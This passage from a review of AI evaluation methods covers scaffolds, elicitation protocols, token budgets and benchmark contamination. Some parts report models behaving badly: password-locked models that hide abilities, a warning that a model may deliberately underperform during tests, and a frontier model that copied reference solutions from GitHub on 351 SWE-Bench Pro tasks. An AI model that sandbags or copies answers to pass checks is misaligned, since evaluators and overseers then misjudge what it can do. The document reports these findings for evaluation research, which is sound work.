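Fine-tuning gave the model most of the benefit of an outside planner. However, Sonnet could explore the code for up to 500 turns before writing a plan, so it may often have found the fault itself and left the smaller model only the repair.

It is also unclear how much of the fine-tuning gain came from planning. A version trained only on the planning turns scored 53.8% without a plan. Thangarajah and colleagues attribute this to habits such as breaking work into steps. But those turns included a lot of code exploration in Claude Code, so the model may simply have become better at using Claude Code's tools. Without a plan, the gain was only 1.6 points in OpenCode and 3.8 in mini-SWE-agent, neither of which the model had seen in this training.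 The study didn't include a version trained on runs without plans, which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

### Rebuilding scaffolds automatically

Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that better models won't make scaffolds unnecessary. They point out that Claude Code's developers redesigned parts of its scaffold as models improved but didn't remove them. They also cite a report that the assumptions built into scaffolds go out of date faster than models improve. The report is also consistent with scaffolds becoming unnecessary, because an outdated assumption may be a workaround for a weakness that newer models no longer have.

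Their other evidence is the automated search by Lin, Liu and colleagues, which started from the shell-only scaffold. In each round, GPT-5.4 attempted every task at least twice. A second copy of the model searched the records of these attempts for the causes of failures, and a third edited the scaffold. The third copy could change the instructions, tools, saved notes and middleware (code that runs between the model's turns), but not the grader or the model's reasoning budget. It also had to predict which tasks each edit would fix or break, and the software undid edits that proved ineffective in the next round.

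Ten rounds took about 32 hours and raised the success rate from 69.7% to 77.0%. That gain of 7.3 points, or between six and seven of the 89 tasks, is smaller than the double-digit gains that Zhang, Xu and colleagues say the method produces on frontier models. The 77.0% score may be too high, because Lin, Liu and colleagues used the same tasks to improve the scaffold, choose the best of the ten rounds and report the result.

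Adding only the final scaffold's saved notes to the original scaffold raised the score to 75.3%. Adding only its tools raised the score to 73.0%, and adding only its middleware raised it to 71.9%, but adding only its new instructions lowered it to 67.4%. These are differences of only a few tasks, but they suggest that a strong model gains more from useful facts and tools than from advice on how to work.

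The finished scaffold also helped other models on the same tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained 10.1 points, Qwen 3.6 Plus 6.3 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 5.1. GPT-5.4 gained 2.3 points at both its medium and highest reasoning settings. The smaller gain is consistent with stronger models needing less help, although more runs hit the time limit at the highest setting. On SWE-bench Verified, the score rose only from 75.2% to 75.6%, or two more tasks out of 500, but the model used 12% fewer tokens.

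*Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) reports a similar improvement from another automated search, whose scaffold raised Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from 68.3% to 78.3% on 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks, a gain of six tasks.

### New tasks and unfamiliar games

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a gain carries over to new tasks. It split a corrected version of Terminal-Bench 2 into 45 tasks for the search, 10 for choosing the best scaffold and 34 for the final test. Three models averaged 63.2% on the final test both before and after the search.

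The test had only 34 tasks, so it could easily have missed a gain of a few points. The search was also more limited than the original, because it made one attempt per task in each round and lacked the component that searched public scaffolds for ideas. Even so, the result makes it doubtful that the full original gain of 7.3 points would carry over.

Much of the apparent gain from a search may come from making more attempts. On the full set of tasks, Wang, Zhu and colleagues had each model make five attempts in the original scaffold and choose one as the best. This raised the average score from 68.2% to 72.3%, while a search without test results lowered it to 67.4%. A search with test results solved 79.0% of the tasks in at least one attempt, compared with 82.0% for five attempts in the original scaffold.

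Scaffold changes helped much more on ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments. Here the models could revise their scaffolds for each game as they played. The table gives average scores on the 25 public games. A higher score means solving more of a game with fewer actions.

| What the model could change | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.3 | 21.1 |
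| Saved notes | 59.3 | 25.9 |
| Notes, tools and other parts | 77.5 | 38.2 |

The models wrote tools that compared successive images of the game or recorded which states they had visited. Wang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that a shell and a basic prompt are enough for most solvable Terminal-Bench tasks, but that tools made for an unfamiliar game help the model play it. A better model might therefore use more scaffolding than a weaker one, but the model would write it instead of a developer.

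### A search that short reasoning cannot replace

There is also a theoretical reason to expect scaffolds to remain useful. A model has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of steps in sequence before each token. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) uses path-finding to show what this limit may prevent a model from doing. The task is to decide whether any route leads from one point to another in a directed graph, which is a set of points connected by one-way edges.

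In their example, the model can only answer whether there is an edge from one point to another, which it can do by looking up the pair in a table. The scaffold keeps a list of the points it has reached. In each round, it queries the model about edges from the newest points to those it hasn't reached, and it stops when a round adds no new points.

Suppose the edges are A→B, B→D, C→D and D→E, and the search starts at A:

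| Round | Newest points | Edge found | Reached so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A→B | A, B |
| 2 | B | B→D | A, B, D |
| 3 | D | D→E | A, B, D, E |
| 4 | E | None | A, B, D, E |

E can be reached from A, but C can't. For N points, this method needs at most N² questions, or 25 here.

Gai and colleagues compare this with a model that gets the whole graph and has to answer by itself after a short piece of reasoning. Their argument has four steps:

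1. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, a circuit with a constant number of layers can simulate a model with a fixed number of layers. The circuit's size may grow polynomially with the input, and its gates can take majority votes. Complexity theorists call the class of problems such circuits can solve TC⁰.
2. Short reasoning doesn't take the model outside this class. "Short" means at most about c · log₂(n) tokens, where n is the length of the input and c is a constant. With a vocabulary of two tokens and c = 1, an input of length one million allows 20 tokens of reasoning, which gives about a million possible texts. A circuit can check them all in parallel with only two extra layers.
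3. Path-finding in a directed graph is among the hardest problems in a class called NL. A machine can solve these problems with very little memory if it is allowed to guess. For path-finding, it guesses a route one point at a time and remembers little more than its current position. If circuits of the kind in step 1 could solve path-finding, they could solve every problem in NL.
4. It is widely believed, though unproved, that they cannot solve every problem in NL. If so, no model of this kind can answer correctly for every graph.

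The result concerns all possible graphs as their size grows. A model might still be right on nearly every graph people give it, and a large enough model can handle all graphs up to any fixed size.

The argument also doesn't apply to longer reasoning. With 1,000 tokens instead of 20, there would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible texts, far too many for the circuit in step 2 to check. A model could write out the search in those tokens, and current reasoning models often write thousands. The theorem therefore shows that the sequential work has to happen somewhere, but not that it has to happen in a scaffold.

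### Training a model on its scaffold's records

Gai and colleagues also tested whether a model could learn to do a scaffold's work. They called the original model with its scaffold the teacher, trained a student on records of the teacher's runs, and then had the student work without the scaffold.

One test used Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes a box to a target, on a five-by-five grid. A model with only 680,000 parameters used a scaffold based on A* search, which repeatedly explores the position that seems closest to a solution. The model solved about 99% of ordinary puzzles and 98% of a set with longer solutions. Students of the same size did much worse, even with more data or longer training. Larger students narrowed the gap from 65 points to 13, but none matched the teacher. With a different scaffold, which used a checker to decide when to undo moves, the largest students outperformed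 the teacher.

Longer reasoning helped in a test on arithmetic expressions with 20 operations. The model matched its scaffolded version once it had learned to write at least 19 of the 20 steps. The scaffold had an unusual advantage because it could check each proposed step against the correct solution.

The most realistic test ran Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, on 500 competition mathematics problems with its thinking mode switched off. The model alone solved about 31% of them. In the largest scaffold, 64 calls each attempted the problem, 16 calls each combined four of those solutions, four calls combined the results, and one call produced the final answer. These 85 calls raised the score to 43.6%.

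Gai and colleagues then trained the same model, as a student, to write out such a run as one long response. For small scaffolds, the student recovered most of the gain. As the scaffolds grew, its score levelled off near 36%, then collapsed with three rounds of combining. Training more of the model's parameters helped little, but a 4-billion-parameter student outscored the teacher.

Gai and colleagues take this as evidence that absorbing a scaffold may require a larger model. But a 4-billion-parameter model is usually better at mathematics anyway, so its success doesn't show that it was better at absorbing the scaffold. The theorem doesn't fully explain the smaller student's failure, because it covers only short reasoning, while the students in the Sokoban and mathematics tests wrote out whole searches or sets of solutions. Those that failed may have done so because each step was too hard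 for a small network or because mistakes accumulated. All the students learned by imitation, so reinforcement learning or a thinking mode might have given a different result.

The records can also be too long to train on. Gai and colleagues ran a similar scaffold on QED-Nano, a 4-billion-parameter model trained to write mathematical proofs. Scaffolds with five to seven calls did not clearly improve its results. One with 40 calls did, but its full record was about 1.4 million tokens long, more than five times the context window they considered for training. A scaffold can discard most of that text between calls, but a model trained to imitate the full record has to fit all of it in its context window.

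### Training models inside a scaffold

Open programming models are often trained on records made in OpenHands. Thangarajah and colleagues tested how well several open models work outside the scaffold they were trained in, using SWE-bench Verified. They also tested the models these were trained from. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
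|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 |
| Nebius-30B, trained from it in OpenHands | 49.7 | 46.0 | 35.8 | 20.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| SWE-Lego, trained from it in OpenHands | 52.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 37.6 |
| Nex-N1, trained from it on several formats | 50.5 | 50.8 | 26.2 | 15.6 |

Training improved these models in almost every scaffold, but by very different amounts. Nebius-30B gained 24.5 points in OpenHands and only 6.4 in mini-SWE-agent. SWE-Lego scored worse than its starting model in OpenCode because most of its tool calls were in a format OpenCode couldn't parse. Some of the differences may come from how the tests were run. Every OpenHands score in the table except Qwen3-32B's was previously reported, while Thangarajah and colleagues measured the scores in the other three scaffolds themselves.

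Reinforcement learning can have the same limitation. *LEGO-RL* (2026) compares KAT-Coder-V2.5-Dev with the model its developers started from. KAT-Coder-V2.5-Dev scored 3.4 points higher in Claude Code, the scaffold its developers had used for their reported results, but 0.4 points lower in the OpenHands SDK.

Training in several scaffolds is an obvious remedy, but the evidence for it is limited. Nex-N1's mixed training data helped it more in Claude Code than in the other two unfamiliar scaffolds. *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (2026) tests six versions of a model in four scaffolds. The versions include an untrained one and several trained across scaffolds. Averaged across scaffolds, the versions' scores differ by at most 0.91 points, while the scaffolds' scores, averaged across versions, differ by up to 7.13. Because training had so little effect, the experiment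 can't show what a more successful method would achieve.

A developer who sells the model and scaffold together can instead improve both at once. *WHALE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) alternated between training a small Qwen model on its own successful runs and searching for a better scaffold. On search questions, mathematics and chess puzzles, this beat training only the model or changing only the scaffold by 8 to 24 points. In mathematics, changing the scaffold barely helped until the model had been trained a little. Alternating in small steps also beat finishing the model's training before starting on the scaffold, by 5 points on search questions and 9 in mathematics.

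These gains may be somewhat inflated, because Kim and colleagues reported each method's best result on the test set, which had only 60 mathematics problems. The small model also had help from a proprietary frontier model, which proposed WHALE's scaffold changes, according to *JoMoHa* (2026), which trains the model that writes the scaffold as well. In *HarnessX* (2026), joint training had a smaller advantage over changing only the scaffold, with peak scores of 41.7% against 37.4% on GAIA and 54.0% against 49.0% on the shopping benchmark WebShop.

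Much less is known about the largest commercial pairs of model and scaffold. Wang, Zhu and colleagues describe Claude Code and Codex as designed together with their companies' models, but neither had a clear advantage in METR's tests. Outsiders can't retrain those models to measure the effect. Thangarajah and colleagues recommend publishing a score from at least one scaffold that the model wasn't trained in, which would help buyers who plan to use the model in a different scaffold.

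## How do evaluators find out what a model can do at its best?

A pass shows that a model can do a task in at least one setup, provided that it didn't cheat and the grader was right. A model that fails in the setup the tester chose may lack the ability, but it may also have misread an unclear prompt, refused, struggled with a broken tool or run out of tokens.

Evaluators use elicitation, which means finding the prompts, tools, scaffolds or extra training that bring out a model's best performance. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test recorded and what the same model achieves when better elicited. A failure is much stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability after someone has worked on the setup. Suppose a tester thinks a model is as likely as not to have an ability, and a capable model would succeed only 40% of the time in a rough setup. One failure then lowers the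 probability that the model is capable from 50% to 37.5%. If a capable model would succeed 95% of the time in a better setup, one failure there lowers the probability from 50% to about 5%.

A model's score can depend heavily on its scaffold. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified in a simple scaffold with a shell, a Python interpreter and a file editor. It solved about 33% of the tasks, with at most 50 messages and 2 million tokens per task. In the best public scaffold known to use the same model, it solved 62.2%. Such scaffolds typically use more computation, and their prompts are written for the benchmark, for example to tell the model to isolate the bug, write tests and retry. Part of the 29-point gap may therefore not carry over to other work. Even so, a tester with only the simple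 scaffold would have missed nearly half of what the model could do on this benchmark.

The measured gap also depends on how much work has gone into elicitation. Pimpale and colleagues forecast that by January 2026 the best models would solve 54% of SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 87% with the best available. For Cybench, a set of security tasks, they forecast 55% and 66%, and they thought the difference was smaller probably because less work had been done on elicitation. The 54% forecast now looks too low, since Lin, Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, solved about 75% with only a shell. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method did not account for the growing use of computation during a test.

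### Compute-equivalent gain

A gain of 29 points on one benchmark is hard to compare with a gain of 5 points on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to improve a model as much as the new technique does. The calculation has four steps:

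1. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute C, without the technique.
2. Measure its performance with the technique.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model would need to reach the higher performance without the technique.
4. Divide C′ by C.

One of their examples is Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model that other researchers had fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and three other tools. Its training took about 1.5 × 10²² arithmetic operations. On question answering, it beat OPT-66B, a model with ten times as many parameters and no tools. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so OPT's 66 billion parameters and 280 billion tokens required 1.1 × 10²³ operations. The gain is

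1.1 × 10²³ / 1.5 × 10²² ≈ 7

Davidson and colleagues treat 7 as a lower bound because Toolformer outperformed OPT-66B rather than just matching it. The bound is rough, though, because OPT-66B was trained on only about four tokens per parameter, far below the ratio of about 20 that gives the lowest loss for a given training budget. A better-balanced model might have matched OPT-66B with less compute.

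The same tools gave a compute-equivalent gain of more than 20 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates, where Toolformer beat GPT-3, but no gain on translation. A compute-equivalent gain therefore applies only to a particular technique on a particular benchmark. It is also meaningless when a model can't do the task at all without the technique.

Most of the techniques in the survey improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, while fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the compute used for pre-training. These figures are now mainly of historical interest. On many benchmarks, for example, chain-of-thought prompting improved performance more than a ninefold increase in training compute would, but Davidson and colleagues already found smaller gains with newer models.

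### How METR sorts failures

In 2024, METR published guidelines for estimating what a model could do after a moderate amount of further work, without requiring the tester to do all of that work. The tester starts with a development set of tasks, separate from the test set, and gives the model at least basic fine-tuning for following instructions and using tools, along with the best available scaffold. The tester then reads the failed runs and sorts them by cause.

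| Kind of failure | Example | On development tasks | On test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The scaffold cuts off the instructions, or the model refuses | Fix it | Fix it and rerun, or count the run as a success |
| Real | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept | Try to improve it through training or a better scaffold | Leave it as a failure |
| Tradeoff | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Fix it without fitting these tasks too closely | Treat it as spurious, or leave whatever the earlier fix didn't solve |

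The tester repeats this until no spurious failures remain and the tester has worked on every major type of failure. If new types keep appearing, the tester can stop after dealing with the five main causes. The model attempts the test set only after this work is done.

How evaluators treat spurious failures can change the result considerably. Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 test tasks, fails 25 for real reasons and fails 15 because of a software fault. The raw score is 60%. Counting the 15 as successes gives 75%, but if the model would have solved those tasks as often as the others, rerunning them would give about 71%. Using 75% is sensible for evaluators who want to avoid underestimating a danger, but it would be unfair in a comparison with another model.

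METR also asks evaluators to explain in writing every test run that fell short and to declare that they know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically. Ideally, another team then tries to find one. Low success on easy tasks suggests poor elicitation. A much higher score on the development set than on the test set suggests that the evaluators have fitted the setup to the development tasks.

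METR described these recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only", and it had not yet used them in a full evaluation. Whether a failure is real also depends on the tools available at the time. The 2024 list of real failures includes difficulty compressing the record of a long task to fit the context window. By 2026, testers could use standard software that summarises older parts of the record automatically, though a summary can still lose something important.

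METR now uses a shorter version of the same procedure, described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Staff choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures on a small development set. They then run each task in a larger test set six times, about 1,000 runs in all, and check whether the model exploited the scoring or needed more tokens. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

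According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its original time-horizon paper and less on the rest, and treated the results as reasonable lower bounds. This unequal effort makes the gap between two models harder to interpret, because one model's result may be closer to its true limit than the other's.

### Separate tasks for tuning and reporting

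Both versions of METR's procedure hold back the test tasks because the best score among many setups is partly luck. If a tester tries 20 equally good prompts, and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score will on average be nearly 6 points too high. Retesting the chosen prompt on new tasks removes this bias. Such luck may explain why the automated scaffold search by Wang, Zhu and colleagues brought no gain on the tasks they had held back.

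The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, set out its approach in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published in July 2025. Researchers establish a baseline, run a pilot study and keep test data out of the tuning. They look for obvious failures, check that the model is using its tools properly and try the prompting techniques that might help. They also record techniques that didn't work, so colleagues don't repeat them. AISI varies the effort to represent different attackers, since a lone amateur may be unable to build the scaffold a well-funded group would use.

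More detailed advice appeared in July 2026 in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The network brings together nine countries and the European Union. Drawing on AISI's protocol, it recommends dividing a benchmark into three separate parts:

- two to five items for trying things out by hand
- 70 to 80% of the items for tuning prompts and settings
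- 20 to 30% for the final score, which the tester doesn't look at until the tuning is finished

This can leave few questions for the final score. Evaluators might split a 200-question benchmark into 4 questions for exploration, 150 for tuning and 46 for the final score. If the model gets half of those 46 right, the 95% confidence interval extends about 14 percentage points in each direction. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says a very large benchmark needs a smaller share for tuning.

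The network also says testers should grade all outputs by the same rules, but may adapt prompts and settings to each model when they want to know its best performance. They should record every change and its effect, as well as the model version, the reasoning effort, the number of attempts, and whether the developer's safeguards were on. The company hosting a model can weaken its performance by using a faulty chat template or lower numerical precision. A quick comparison with the developer's own scores may reveal such a problem before the full test.

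The network's document is advice, and it leaves tests of agents largely to other guides. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further. As the network notes, an appendix to the code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (the result reflects what the test is meant to measure), external validity (the result applies outside the test) and reproducibility (the result is similar when someone repeats the test). Evaluators who don't disclose their scaffold or budget would have trouble demonstrating reproducibility.

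### What a larger budget reveals

Many tests stop a model after a fixed number of tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), an AISI study, examined how much this limit matters. The study tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models on five benchmarks in one ReAct scaffold, and added earlier results from two cybersecurity tests. On the five benchmarks, each run could use 5 to 30 million tokens, which is ten to a thousand or more times the usual amount. When the record of a run passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced older turns with a summary. The models could submit up to 999 answers, and in half of the runs they received feedback after each answer on whether it was right.

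AISI's summary of this work, *More compute, more capability*, reports that raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million improved performance on two software benchmarks by about 25%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, a budget of up to 5 million tokens improved performance by about 22%. But on the medical benchmark HealthBench, every model's performance levelled off within the usual budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when a model can check its work, for example by running code.

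In the runs where the models received feedback on whether each answer was right, they had the equivalent of a perfect verifier. This is realistic in cybersecurity, because an attacker can often see whether a break-in worked, but someone who asks an academic question usually has no such check.

The cybersecurity results show how quickly the token budget needed for further gains rises. In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular reported in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that each doubling of the budget raised AISI's success rate by about the same number of percentage points. As an illustration, they describe a model that solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and might solve 30% with 50 million. That is about 5.4 points for each of the 4.6 doublings, so the next 5.4 points would require doubling the budget again, to 100 million tokens.

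About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. At the higher limit, a run cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At $10 a run, five attempts at each of the 71 short cybersecurity tasks in the study by McFadyen and colleagues would cost roughly $3,550 per model. A government institute can afford this, but a small research group comparing ten models would find it much harder.

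A fixed token budget tends to cut off the longest tasks first. AISI estimates that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's work, and billions on a week's work. None of the models it tested could complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

Token budgets therefore strongly affect time horizons. AISI estimates that, 80% of the time, the best current models can complete cybersecurity tasks about 2 hours long with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours long with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because the longest task in this set takes 12 hours. Newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do, so the budget also affects how fast the field seems to be progressing. Over the past year, the estimated trend was about 60% steeper with the larger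 budget.

Not every test shows such gains. When METR quadrupled the budget for Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, the preliminary result barely changed. Readers can't tell from a single score whether a larger budget would help, so AISI recommends publishing a curve of success against budget. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the final score is only a lower bound. If it has levelled off, more tokens alone probably won't help, although a different scaffold still might.

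### What published papers leave out

Most papers give too little information for this kind of judgement. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) used a language model to extract details from 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education and science. They could obtain the full text of 4,766. Only 18.4% of these reported when the test took place. Of the full texts on models with an optional reasoning mode, 21.2% reported whether it was on, although this setting clearly affected scores in Ku's tests.

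The papers also tended to use weaker models than the best ones available. Gringras and Salahshoor measured this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The median paper's strongest model was 10.45 points behind the best public model at the time of the test. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart.

The size of that lag is uncertain because the researchers had to estimate most of the test dates. In the 746 papers that gave a date and used a model with an index score, the median lag was only 3.52 points. Papers that report their methods carefully may also use newer models, so the smaller figure may not be typical either. The audit didn't repeat any tests, and nobody knows how many conclusions would change with a stronger model or better elicitation. But about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general,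 which a test of one older model in one setup can't support.

### When fine-tuning reveals an ability and when it teaches one

A little training may bring out abilities that prompts and scaffolds do not. Greenblatt and Roger (2024) tested this in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, using models whose hidden abilities they knew. They trained the models to perform worse on certain tasks unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the full performance without it. Training on a few good demonstrations was often enough. Training on one hidden ability could also unlock others, including some behind different passwords.

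This is good evidence that fine-tuning can recover an ability that earlier fine-tuning suppressed. An ability that a model never shows for some other reason might be harder to reach. Greenblatt and Roger also warn that the method may be unreliable without good demonstrations, which people may be unable to write if the model is better than they are. Human demonstrations can even teach a model a worse method. In an example from Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, agents working on machine-learning research tasks checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did. Training the agents to imitate people could remove this habit, which helped them.

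Too much training has the opposite problem, because the model may learn the task from the examples. The tester then measures an ability that the original model didn't have. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that instruction tuning and reinforcement learning can each draw out an existing ability or create a new one, so the choice of method doesn't show which happened.

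A fine-tuned model can also succeed by using a shortcut. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) gives the example of a model that judges the sentiment of a text. It might do well on the training data just by recognising negative words, but it would then misjudge a sentence such as "not bad at all". Testing the tuned model on different kinds of examples would help to expose the shortcut.

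Researchers are trying to make the distinction measurable. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) offers formal definitions for separating the two cases. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) proposes an experiment in which training may change only a random fraction p of the parameters. The idea is that a behaviour the model already has should need fewer changes. The measure is

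R = e(M_t,p) / e(M_t,1)

where e is the score for the behaviour after t training steps, with either a fraction p or all of the parameters free to change. Suppose full training brings two models to a score of 0.8. With 1% of the parameters free, the model under test reaches 0.6 and a similar control model reaches 0.1. The ratios are 0.75 and 0.125, which would suggest that the first model already had most of the behaviour. It might also just be easier to train, so the method compares other behaviours too.

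Whether fine-tuning revealed an ability or taught it matters less for some safety questions. If attackers could obtain a model's parameters and fine-tune it with the same data, the tuned model's score is relevant either way. But if users can only send prompts, the score may overstate what they could get the model to do.

### When a test can limit risk

To conclude that nobody could use a model for a certain kind of harm, a developer needs testers who are at least as good at elicitation as the people they stand in for. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors who stand in for lone terrorists. The contractors probably have more labour and skill than a lone terrorist, and they can read the same published research. Their failure would be reasonable evidence that the terrorists would fail too, as long as neither the model nor the available methods change.

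The methods do change, however. Claude Opus 4.5 did far better on CORE-Bench in Claude Code than in the benchmark's own scaffold, so a limit based on the lower score would have failed as soon as someone changed the software. No team of testers can try everything that outside researchers will invent over the following years. If a model runs only on the developer's own servers, the developer can repeat the tests as scaffolds improve and add safeguards or restrict access if the results become worrying. Once the parameters have been released or stolen, the developer can't impose those restrictions, because people can keep their copies and combine them with any later scaffold.

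Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers leave a safety buffer by applying protective measures before a model reaches the level they consider dangerous. The buffer should be larger when testers have made little effort, when the success curve is still rising or when the developer plans to release the parameters. Past elicitation gains give some idea of how large it should be, but they vary too much between tasks to set a standard size. A model may also deliberately underperform during a test, and better tools and larger budgets may not reveal this.

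## When does the test setup make a model look better than it is?

Better elicitation corrects scores that are too low. A score can also be too high if the model was trained for that kind of test, had access to the answers, or satisfied the grader without doing the task.

### Practice on similar tasks

A model trained on thousands of exam questions with lettered answer choices will do better on MMLU than a model with the same knowledge that was trained on none. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task." It can happen without any of the actual test questions. Adding instruction data to pre-training can be enough, as can choosing the training mix by its benchmark results, and Olmo 3's developers did both.

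To measure the effect, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They split the models at November 2023, because developers' reports began to mention such practices around then, and fitted the scores with

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here A is accuracy, C is pre-training compute, r is the score from guessing, and c is the level of log C below which models only guess. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute. That lead was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

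They then trained every model on the same practice questions before testing it again, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the gap between them shrank to half a point on both tests. As a check, they compared older models with copies that had received one round of practice. The copies led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, similar to the newer models' original lead, and giving both groups further practice removed that lead too.

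The newer models could also have memorised the MMLU questions. To test this, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues changed the format of three benchmarks. The table shows the gap, in points, between newer and older models.

| Benchmark | Full-answer likelihood | Lettered options | Lettered options after equal practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

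If the newer models had memorised MMLU's answers, they should have kept some of their lead on MMLU without the answer letters, and memorisation would not explain why they gained a lead on ARC when letters were added. Most of their advantage on MMLU therefore seems to come from skill with lettered questions rather than knowledge.

The GSM8K result is harder to interpret, because training on 600,000 mathematics problems probably teaches a model some mathematics as well as a format. A newer model that learned the same things in pre-training can really solve such problems, so its score is accurate for someone who needs a model to solve them. But the 19 points are misleading as evidence that the model is better in general or makes better use of compute. Before the extra training, for example, Qwen 1.5 looked clearly better than Llama 2, and the Pythia models scored no better than chance. Afterwards,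 all three families followed nearly the same trend.

Benchmarks also rank models more similarly when every model is first tuned on each benchmark's own training set. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks with and without this tuning. Tuning raised the average Kendall's τ between two benchmarks' rankings from 0.52 to 0.76. This means that, on average, two benchmarks put about 88% of model pairs in the same order, up from 76%.

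That agreement may be somewhat overstated, since the researchers had excluded six benchmarks for anomalies such as tuning that failed to help more than a fifth of the models. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters. The method also needs a training set for each benchmark (at least 1,000 examples in this study) and permission to fine-tune every model, which rules out many agent benchmarks and some commercial models. It ranks models by what they can do after tuning, so someone who plans to use a model as it is still needs the ordinary score.

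### Test questions in the training data

Contamination is a more serious problem than practice because it means the training data contains the test questions or their answers. Developers look for it by comparing the training data with the test. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), for instance, describes comparing 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items by checking for exact matches, near-duplicates and similar meaning. Exact matching alone misses paraphrased questions and can miss datasets derived from a benchmark, according to *BAITBENCH* (2026).

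Outsiders usually can't search the training data, so they have to test whether the model has memorized the tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported such a test on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. For at least some tasks, each model could reproduce the original repair, or details of the problem report word for word. Many developers train their models on the public projects that SWE-bench's tasks come from.

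GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter with a specific name that the problem report didn't give. The model's reasoning mentioned the parameter and the software version that introduced it. Memory helped because the task was faulty. A programmer who saw only the report would have had to guess the name.

OpenAI did not estimate how many points contamination adds, and a model that recalls some repairs might have solved those tasks anyway. Contamination distorts comparisons between models more than it distorts the scaffold experiments on SWE-bench Verified. A model has memorized the same repairs whichever scaffold it uses, so much of the effect should cancel out when only the scaffold changes.

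### Answers within reach during the test

A model can also find the answer online or in a leftover file during the test. CAISI, the AI centre of the US standards agency NIST, calls this solution contamination. It can happen even when the benchmark is newer than the model.

The largest published example comes from the audit for SWE-Bench Pro V2 in October 2026. Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model had copied the reference solution from GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. The other 114 account for 15.6 percentage points of its original score on the 731-task benchmark.

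Some of the 114 may have failed by chance, as they might in any rerun. Dan and colleagues cite a separate repair of the same benchmark that helps to show how much chance matters. When the benchmark's developers blocked leaks, 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 of its failures became passes. Chance alone would produce about as many changes in each direction, so most of that loss was real. The 237 successes that survived show that a model may copy an answer it could have worked out.

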